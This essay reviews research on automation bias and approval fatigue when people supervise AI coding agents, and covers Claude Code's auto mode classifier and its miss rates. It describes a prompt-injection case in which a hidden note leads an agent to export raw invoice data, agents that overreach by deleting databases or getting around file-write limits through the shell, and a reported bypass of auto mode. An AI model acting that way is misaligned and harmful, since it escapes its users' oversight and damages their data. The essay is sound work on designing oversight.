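How careful users say they are depends heavily on how the question is worded. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permission requests, but only 47.7% said they read them carefully, so at least 24 people claimed the first but not the second. Both figures are self-reported and don't measure how often people catch a request they should refuse.

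Claims of diligence also predicted behaviour poorly in Li and colleagues' experiment. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. The developers' stated intentions differed from what they did.

Questions with checkable answers avoid some of these problems. Wu and colleagues asked people what would happen to a logged-in user's searches during private browsing, rather than whether they understood private browsing, and compared their answers with the truth. Researchers could similarly ask developers whether their agent can read a particular file outside the project without a permission prompt, then have the agent try.

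## Remedies that try to keep the user attentive, and how they did in trials

Telling people to check more is easy, but in Skitka's flight simulator it had no measurable effect. Researchers have tried stronger remedies, and a few worked better.

### Letting people see the system fail

Watching a system fail may persuade people to keep checking it, even if a written warning would not. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students who ran the life support of a simulated spacecraft. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training.

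In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The second group had also looked at the instruments about a third more often between alarms. Each group had only about ten people, but a gap as large as 80% to 18% is unlikely to be chance.

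The gap had almost closed by the second time the aid missed something, when only 22% of the students who had been warned but not trained overlooked the miss. One real failure had apparently taught them what the others had learned in training. The training therefore saved people from one mistake, which would matter far more outside a simulator if it deleted a production database.

The students also learned to distrust only the part of the aid that had failed. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the instruments more closely while the aid was silent. A developer who has seen an agent delete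 the wrong folder might similarly read every deletion carefully but approve an upload without looking.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, used the same simulated spacecraft in 2010 to study how long one failure keeps people careful. For half of their 88 students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the very start. It then worked correctly for 30 minutes or two hours before giving another wrong diagnosis. The number of students who followed the final one was:

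| Length of session | Aid had failed at the start | No earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| Two hours | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

Overall, seeing an early failure cut the error rate from 20% to 5%, but nearly all of the difference came from the short sessions. In the two-hour sessions, students who had seen an early failure still checked more of the information needed to verify each diagnosis (97%, compared with 92% for the others), and took no measurably longer. It is unclear whether this extra checking still prevented errors after two hours. Two hours is also much shorter than the weeks it took the drivers who used partial automation to become inattentive.

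Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that would have shown it was wrong. Four of those five seemed to have taken in little of what they saw, so users may check less carefully than a record of what they opened suggests. Seeing failures reduces automation bias for a while but doesn't prevent it, which is also what Parasuraman and Manzey concluded about training in general.

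### Planting threats for people to find

An employer can keep planting failures after training ends, during real work. Airports do this with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they caught them. The aim is to make threats less rare, since people miss rare targets more often. In laboratory searches by Wolfe and colleagues (2007), short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when the targets became rare again.

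A coding tool could do the same with harmless imitations of dangerous commands. Anthropic planted such commands to measure how many its testers caught, but planting them regularly might also keep users alert. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that when someone misses them, an employer could respond with a break, a change of task or retraining.

One missed canary (a dangerous command planted as a test) is weak evidence that a user is inattentive, because even a user who catches 60% of dangerous commands misses 40% of them. Five misses in a row are much stronger evidence. This user would miss five in a row only 1% of the time, while a user who catches 10% would do so 59% of the time. If the tool plants one canary in every 100 prompts, it takes 500 prompts to plant five.

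At that rate, and with one real danger in 10,000 prompts, users would see about 100 planted commands for every real one. They would soon learn that a dangerous command is almost certainly a test. This may not matter if they get used to refusing such commands anyway. But they would practise only on the kinds of danger the company thought to plant, and players of the baggage-screening game were especially bad at spotting items that hardly ever appeared.

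### Phishing tests and the lessons that follow them

Many offices already plant threats by sending employees fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page of advice, an approach that *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) calls embedded training.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), tested phishing training on more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation over eight months. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training page or to an error page that taught nothing. Across ten different emails, employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often. An attacker may need only one click, and the training groups still clicked about 120 times per 1,000 emails, compared with 138 for the error-page group, on a simple average of the ten emails.

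The choice of email affected how many employees were fooled far more than the training did. Among employees who got no training page, 1.6% fell for a fake message about an Outlook password and 31% fell for one about vacation policy.

The effect was probably small in part because few people read the advice. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Most were uninterested from the start rather than tired of the lessons, since they completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones.

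Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later fake email, but people who finish a lesson they could have closed may already be more careful. Those who completed several non-interactive lessons were 15% more likely to click, which could also reflect differences between the employees rather than an effect of the lessons.

Employees also had to take a general security course once a year, but those who had taken it recently clicked as often as those who had taken it months earlier. This could mean that the course was useless or that its benefit never faded. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation, because in earlier studies people's scores on security quizzes fell back within a few months of training.

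*Phishing in Organizations*, by Lain and colleagues, followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received embedded training did worse than those who didn't. In a smaller trial by the same researchers, training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for failing again, so people may benefit more from being reminded than from the training's content.

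These trials don't show whether planting threats works. In Ho and colleagues' trial, the untrained employees also received the fake emails, so the comparison measures only the effect of the lessons. The trial suggests that a coding tool shouldn't rely on a tutorial that appears after a user approves a planted command, since the user will probably close it and get back to work.

### Warnings before the work starts

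A warning takes less time than training because people can read it in a few seconds. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells. An AI system recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about all ten samples of one type. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

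In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. In the other two, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment and message | With the AI | After it was off |
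|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no message | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The general warning seemed to cut errors by almost half in the second experiment. In the third, which used a nearly identical procedure, it did almost nothing while the AI was on. When the two experiments are pooled, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. That is a worthwhile gain for one screen of text, but people who saw the warning still made far more of these errors than those who worked alone.

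Vicente and Matute conclude that messages should stress the risk of error rather than accuracy. People shown "20% wrong" did better than people shown "80% correct", but the difference was not statistically significant. They also conclude from the third experiment that the warning stopped people from repeating the AI's mistake in their own later work. Once the AI was turned off, people who had seen the warning did about as well as those who had never used the AI, but not significantly better than those who had used the AI without it.

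In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants who used the AI said they had noticed errors. On average, these participants estimated its error rate at about 20%, whether or not they had seen the warning; the true rate was 17%. They still followed its wrong recommendations, much as Skitka's students relied too heavily on an aid they underestimated. Telling people that the AI can be wrong adds little if they already know it. Naming the type of sample it got wrong might have helped much more.

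The conditions also favoured the warning, because it had a screen to itself and came just before a task of about 15 minutes. A disclaimer in a chat product stays in the same place for months, and most people in Li and colleagues' experiment didn't notice theirs.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations of the AI's advice did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. This is a problem in practice because users tend to switch off protections that annoy them.

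The trial with specialists in causal inference showed that people who form an opinion first can still be influenced by the AI. The method also suits some tasks better than others. A doctor can make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but a developer can't predict each of an agent's next 200 commands. The developer could list in advance which files the job should touch and compare the agent's actions with that list. But the list would resemble the standing rules in Yan's experiment, which protected people least.

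### Asking at better moments

Coding agents often stop for a check before an action, but many agents for office and web tasks do the whole job and let the user check only the result. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for a compromise in *When Should Users Check?* by building a model that schedules checks to minimise the total time a task is likely to take, including time spent redoing work after an error.

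A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose that a check takes c seconds, each step goes wrong with probability q, and redoing a step takes r seconds. If the user checks every m steps, an error means redoing about m/2 steps on average. The expected cost per step is then roughly

c/m + qrm/2

which is lowest when

m = √(2c / qr)

If a check takes ten seconds, redoing a step takes 20 seconds and 12.5% of steps contain an error, the user should check about every three steps. (Zhou and colleagues used the 20-second and 12.5% figures for an online shopping task.) If instead only one step in 10,000 goes wrong, the user should check every 100 steps. So a better agent leaves the user with a longer stretch of almost certainly correct work to review at once, and people find such work hard to check carefully.

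In the trial, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks placed by the model, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Most participants (81%) preferred the extra checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted the work. The checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but by only 2% when the mistake came midway, and they increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

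The agent made a mistake in six of each person's seven tasks, so participants had good reason to check its work. The trial also compared a few checks with a single check at the end, so it supports adding checks to an agent that never asks for them, but doesn't show what happens when an agent that asks constantly starts asking less.

Checks every few steps also come at the wrong time for dangerous actions, because the user reviews what the agent has already done. That is soon enough to fix a wrong item in a shopping basket but too late to stop a database being deleted. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. To prevent irreversible damage, these checks have to come before the action.

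### Prompts that describe consequences

A well-timed prompt still fails if the user can't tell what they are approving. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw data.

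The researchers showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
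| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last kind of prompt showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It didn't indicate whether this was allowed, so the volunteer still had to compare the planned action with the instructions.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence cut unsafe approvals by a further eight percentage points, but with only 20 people per group, the true effect could be anywhere from a 20-point reduction to a four-point increase. In the hardest cases, where the violation depended on links across several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 requests with either version.

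The consequence prompt took about 17 seconds longer than the short description, and people found it more demanding, so detailed prompts like this make sense only if a tool shows few of them. Suppose again that one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the damage takes 100 hours to repair. Cutting unsafe approvals from 55% to 24% then saves, on average, about 11 seconds of repair per request, which is less than the extra reading takes. If the prompt appears only for a riskier group of requests, of which one in 100 is dangerous, it saves about 18 minutes per request.

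That calculation is probably too optimistic, because half of the requests in the trial were unsafe. People who see one unsafe request in 100 are likely to miss a larger share of the unsafe ones.

### Proposals without a trial

Mitchell and colleagues offer the longest list of remedies for people who supervise AI agents, but their paper reports no experiment. They argue that supervising an agent gradually weakens the skills and attention the work requires, so developers and employers should treat the supervisor's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities.

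Some of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals change how an agent asks for approval. Before an important approval, the agent could ask "What assumption does this approval rest on?" It could also finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. Other proposals change the job, for example through compulsory breaks, task rotation, regular practice without AI, and a ban on approving work when the approver benefits. Older research supports several of these ideas, but Mitchell and colleagues don't test whether the proposals help people catch an agent's mistakes.

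The paper also suggests watching for users who approve actions faster and faster while their approval rate stays the same, or who spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. It proposes only detecting these patterns, though a company could also use them to trigger a pause. Getting faster is not clear evidence of carelessness, because a developer who has learned to recognise safe commands will also speed up. Planted errors could help distinguish the two, since only the careless user should start missing them.

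Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever the employer measures. A developer who knows about the timer can wait ten seconds without reading, just as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel.

The paper also warns that user approvals could distort training, because companies may treat them as a sign that a model did well. If tired users approve anything that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals could teach models to write that way, which would make mistakes even harder to spot. This is a hypothesis, which the paper suggests testing by tracking whether an agent's style changes as its users tire.

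Salerno and colleagues make more modest suggestions based on their interviews and survey. They recommend showing clearly whether an action can be undone and letting users reject a whole approach instead of one command at a time. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may have approved out of tiredness.

Some products already let users do more than approve or reject an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who can then change the details of an action or add information before it runs. This gives attentive users more options, but it doesn't make users pay closer attention.

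### Whether the remedies themselves backfire

The main objection to all these remedies is that people may stop noticing added warnings and checks, or feel safer because of them. The phone-app experiment and the phishing trials provide good evidence that people ignore them. But the employees in Ho and colleagues' study ignored the training page from the beginning, so changing its appearance to prevent habituation probably wouldn't have helped.

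The evidence that warnings reassure people is weaker, partly because Li and colleagues' experiment had no group without a warning. Vicente and Matute included such a group. After their third experiment, people who had used the AI rated their trust in medical AI at 6.2 out of 9 if they had seen the warning and 6.3 if they hadn't. The warning evidently neither reassured them nor made them noticeably more suspicious.

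Training backfired more clearly in Lain and colleagues' large phishing trial, where employees who received it fell for more fake emails than those who didn't. One possible explanation is that the training gave them a false sense of security. But Ho and colleagues found a small benefit from similar training.

With consequence prompts, users may trust the description instead of checking the action. In the trial, people's confidence matched their accuracy better with these prompts than with short descriptions. But the paper cites an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also gave them false confidence.

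The volunteers also saw only correct descriptions. In a separate test, the software that would write them missed seven of 120 violations and couldn't reach a verdict on six more. Attackers may try to exploit such gaps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire users with approvals or show them harmless-looking summaries. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends a further experiment to measure how often people would catch deliberately wrong or incomplete descriptions.

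## Remedies that rely less on the user's attention

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they put a barrier around it. They leave warnings and training for any remaining danger, because those work only while people pay attention. For example, a factory fits a guard over a blade before it puts up a sign. The same order suits AI agents, because in the trial that tested descriptions of consequences, people approved about a quarter of unsafe requests even with the most informative prompts.

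### Limiting what an agent can do

The expected damage from an agent depends on how many dangerous actions it can attempt, what share of them get past the checks, and how much harm each one does. Prompts and automated reviewers reduce only the share that gets through. Narrow access reduces the number of attempts that could ever succeed. Read-only access would have protected Yue's inbox, and it is all an agent needs to write reports from a database.

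Making actions reversible reduces the harm from dangerous commands that a reviewer misses. If a reviewer catches 83% of dangerous commands and each missed one takes 100 hours to repair, the average loss is 17 hours per dangerous command. Raising the catch rate to 99% would cut that loss to one hour. Keeping the catch rate at 83% but adding a backup that shortens each repair to one hour would cut the loss to about ten minutes.

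The backup has to be out of the agent's reach, though. Grigorev's backup disappeared along with his database. In the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions so that a user can undo each group as a unit.

A hard limit is a rule that software enforces regardless of the model's or the user's judgment at the time. In Claude Code, a "deny" rule blocks matching actions in every mode, including the one that skips permission checks. Anthropic's changelog (2026) records another limit, added on 30 October, which stops the agent from writing to files outside its working folders. However, the changelog lists only the built-in tools for writing files, and in many of the incidents Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent used the shell to get around that kind of limit.

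Many sensible rules are also too subtle for a hard limit to enforce. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules in users' instruction files for Claude Code. A model estimated that the tool's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and a comparison with human judgements suggested that the true share was lower. For example, enforcing "Never commit secrets" requires checking what a file contains, but permission rules check only things like the command or the file's location.

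Sandboxes avoid some of this difficulty by restricting everything inside them, but they get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but demanding to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Lockdown Mode is a stricter example. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for people at high risk of attack. The mode limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so an attacker can't use a live request to send data out. OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June 2026, but says most users don't need it.

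People can then concentrate on the few decisions whose consequences are severe and hard to reverse. AI companies increasingly favour this approach. Bengio and colleagues report that Perplexity and Anthropic identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to an American government consultation. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. All three companies sell agents and benefit from fewer interruptions, but the evidence on prompts supports their position.

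OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, combined several of these approaches. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and refused some high-risk tasks. On sensitive sites such as email, it required the user to supervise it actively. Active supervision looks like the weakest of these measures, because it relies on the kind of sustained watching that drivers with partial automation gave up within a month.

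### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, combines hard limits, reversibility and a model's judgement. It applies fixed rules first, including the user's own deny rules. One fixed rule covers commands like the one in the opening scene. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, no mode automatically approves a recognised attempt to delete a critical folder such as the home directory, although people who bypass permission checks can turn off the approval prompt. Auto mode also sets aside the broad standing rules that many users had created.

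Most file reading and most edits inside the project then go ahead without review. Anthropic justifies this partly on the grounds that developers can inspect edits and undo them with version control, which stores earlier versions of a project. But version control can restore only what somebody has saved in it, so an agent that overwrites work not yet saved there may do lasting damage.

Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, it worked in two stages. The first stage gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking. If it objected, the second stage considered the same action again, this time reasoning step by step. Neither stage received the agent's own explanations, so the agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving something. Anthropic published these error rates:

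| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented data-theft attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms, but it also lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions. Anthropic accepted that trade partly because of what happens after a block. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry and the user never sees it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. If false alarms were spread evenly, the first stage alone would reach the 20-block limit after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 for both stages together.

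This spares the user most of the false alarms that cause alert fatigue. Prompts that appear after repeated blocks are also more informative than a prompt before every command. But they interrupt a developer who has been doing something else and now has to work out what the agent was attempting and why the classifier blocked it. The plant operators Bainbridge described had the same problem when an alarm called them back to the controls.

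The 17% miss rate rests on about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The classifier may do worse on those unnoticed cases if people and classifiers tend to miss the same things, as they did in the experiment with paid testers.

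In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. By November, Anthropic's documentation said that an approval had to name both the action and the specific thing that made it dangerous, and that it normally covered only one action. That should help, but the company hasn't published a new miss rate for the same kind of real overreach.

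Other rules changed too. In March the classifier blocked the agent from sending changes straight to a project's main branch, the version everyone shares, but by November it allowed this by default. An unattended run used to end after too many blocks, whereas now the agent carries on without running the blocked action. Some changes made the mode stricter, and Claude Code denies an action if the company's server fails to return a verdict on it. A user who learned in spring what auto mode covers could be wrong by autumn without having changed a setting.

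When auto mode launched, users had to switch it on. In June, Anthropic (2026) extended the option to customers who reach its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The default first changed in August, and by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide. Unattended automated runs still start with manual approval, as do sessions in organisations that use a configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

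### Anthropic's case and Willison's reservations

Anthropic argues that auto mode is safer than permission prompts as people actually use them, and auto mode's classifier blocked far more planted commands than the company's paid testers refused. Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex with Codex's automated reviewer.

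This test is weak evidence about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. With permission checks bypassed, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts, which leaves auto mode almost nothing to improve. The attacks may also have been easier to resist than those a determined opponent would design against the current models, since their designers had optimised them against an older one.

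A test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gives a better idea of what the classifier adds. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and some of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate to expect in ordinary work.

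Some of the evidence from customers is weaker. Gusto, a payroll software company, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, and Anthropic presents this as a sign that the classifier "is doing real work". But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block, so Gusto could see about the same figure even if the classifier had never stopped anything dangerous.

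Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems rather than rely on auto mode, and concedes that the mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request. Some customers follow this advice. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes a Gusto engineer who checks each step by hand when working on live infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro switches back to manual approval before Claude sends reviews to colleagues. Anthropic chose these customers for its website, so their habits don't show how common such caution is.

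Willison (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, written when auto mode launched. He was unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they don't behave the same way every time, and he wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. In August he agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the planted commands had still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past the mode, and again recommended sandboxes and restricted access.

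A simple calculation supports his preference. If a classifier blocks 89% of dangerous actions and its misses are unrelated, an agent that attempts three different ones has about a 30% chance of getting at least one through. A sandbox without network access blocks the hundredth attempt to send data out as reliably as the first, but it doesn't protect the project inside it. Claude Code can run a classifier and a sandbox together, so the disagreement is largely about which should be on by default. Codex already turns its sandbox on by default.

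### Whether a quieter default moves the overconfidence

Developers who no longer see prompts can't be overconfident about having read them, but they could become overconfident in the classifier or in their own review at the end. They might think the classifier reviews every action, when most edits inside the project skip it. One Nuro engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three sets of proposed changes in the morning. Reading those changes wouldn't show whether the agent had sent anything elsewhere during the night.

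People may also delegate more. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The gaps would have lengthened even if people assigned the same work, because auto mode removes prompts and encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. The longer gaps therefore don't imply nine times as much danger, which would exceed the break-even point even for people as inattentive as the paid testers. However, fewer clarifying questions also give users fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding.

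The same Nuro engineer runs three or four sessions at once, which is closer to the kind of increased exposure that would matter. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, which found that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users more reason to neglect it.

Anthropic could use the staggered rollout to measure the effect. Most non-enterprise users got the new default in August and enterprise users got it later, so the company could compare how the two groups' behaviour changed in between, much as Cohen and Einav compared states that passed seat belt laws at different times. It could track how many agents people run at once, how long they leave them unattended, and how often they give agents access to live systems. Enterprise users differ from other users, but that matters less if Anthropic compares each group with its own past behaviour.

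Those records wouldn't show what users believe. Researchers could find out with a short quiz on whether auto mode reviews an edit to a project file or a command that sends changes to the main branch, checking the answers against the current rules. It would also help to know whether people who use auto mode become more relaxed with other agents that have no reviewer, as Viscusi thought parents had with medicines that lacked safety caps. Bengio and colleagues call research on how oversight shifts after release a key priority.

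### Signals that promise less

Companies can also reduce overconfidence by changing what they display. The clearest precedent is the browser padlock. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) explains that encrypted connections were rare when browsers first marked them with a padlock. In 2013 only 14% of the million most popular websites supported them. By 2023 more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used them, as did nearly all phishing sites.

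Google had already redesigned the padlock icon in 2016 after finding that many people misunderstood it, but it found in a later survey that few understood the new version either. So in September 2023 it replaced the padlock with a neutral settings symbol, while still warning people when a connection was not secure. In an earlier test, users with a neutral symbol opened the site's settings more often and didn't seem confused. Google didn't say in its announcement whether fewer people fell for phishing, which would be the best evidence that the change worked.

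Interfaces should mark the exception rather than the normal state. Claude Code's status bar displays "auto mode on" during every session in that mode, which is where most people now start. Like the browser padlock, the phrase could come to mean "safe" to people who have never read what it covers. They would learn more from a warning that appears when the reviewer is off or when the agent has access to a live system.

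The wording matters too. In October, Anthropic told users of its apps that under auto mode "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked". Its documentation says the mode "does not guarantee safety". The second statement is more accurate, but a plain list of what the mode doesn't review would be more useful than either. The effect would probably still be modest. In Wu and colleagues' study of private browsing, the explanations that named who could still see a user's activity raised scores by less than one question out of 14.

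Since February 2026, OpenAI has put an "Elevated Risk" label on a short list of features in ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser. In Codex, for example, the label appears on the screen where developers give the agent network access, with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when such access is appropriate. Users therefore see the warning when they are about to take on the risk, and it doesn't interrupt their later work.

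These labels could have the same side effect as fact-checkers' warnings, which Pennycook and colleagues found made headlines without a warning seem more believable. Users may assume that an unlabeled feature is safe, when OpenAI may only consider its risks acceptable for general use. OpenAI plans to remove each label once the company's protections are good enough, and users may take its removal to mean that the danger has gone. OpenAI hasn't published a test of how users interpret the labels.

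### Who is responsible for a mistake that someone approved

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must also be able to stop the system and override its output.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm VdA. An ordinary coding agent probably falls outside both categories.

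Knowing about automation bias is a weak protection against it. Most people in Vicente and Matute's third experiment noticed that the AI made errors and still followed its wrong advice. The power to override a system is also of little use to someone who doesn't notice the mistake. A company could therefore provide a warning, a stop button and a named overseer who still catches very few errors. A better test of oversight would be to plant errors and publish the share that overseers catch.

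Human review that is mostly nominal can also shift blame. If a tool asks before every command, its maker can point to the user's approval when something goes wrong, even if it knows that most users would have approved. Such a prompt protects the company more than the user's files. The keypress is also poor evidence of consent when the user couldn't tell what the command would do. Anthropic's classifier similarly mistook a vague request for permission to take a destructive action.

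The argument has limits, because users control things that the company can't. They decide whether to give an agent the password to a live database and whether to keep a separate backup. They would have less reason to be careful if someone else always paid for the damage. It seems fairer to hold each party responsible for what it can control. The company would answer for the reviewer's failures and for misleading descriptions of the reviewer, and the user for the access they knowingly granted. In a workplace, the employer also decides how much time people have for checking. Bengio and colleagues say that no single party controls every safeguard on an agent, and they describe methods for attributing responsibility as "still nascent".

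When auto mode's classifier wrongly allows an action, the mistake can't be blamed on a user's approval. Yet Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes by hand, which leaves them with the decisions that can do the most damage. The Gusto engineer accepts this, telling Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". That is reasonable if he can recognise those decisions in advance and see what he is approving. Anthropic made a small change in this direction on 30 October, when Claude Code stopped letting users approve a blocked action from its list of recent blocks unless they could read the whole command on the screen.
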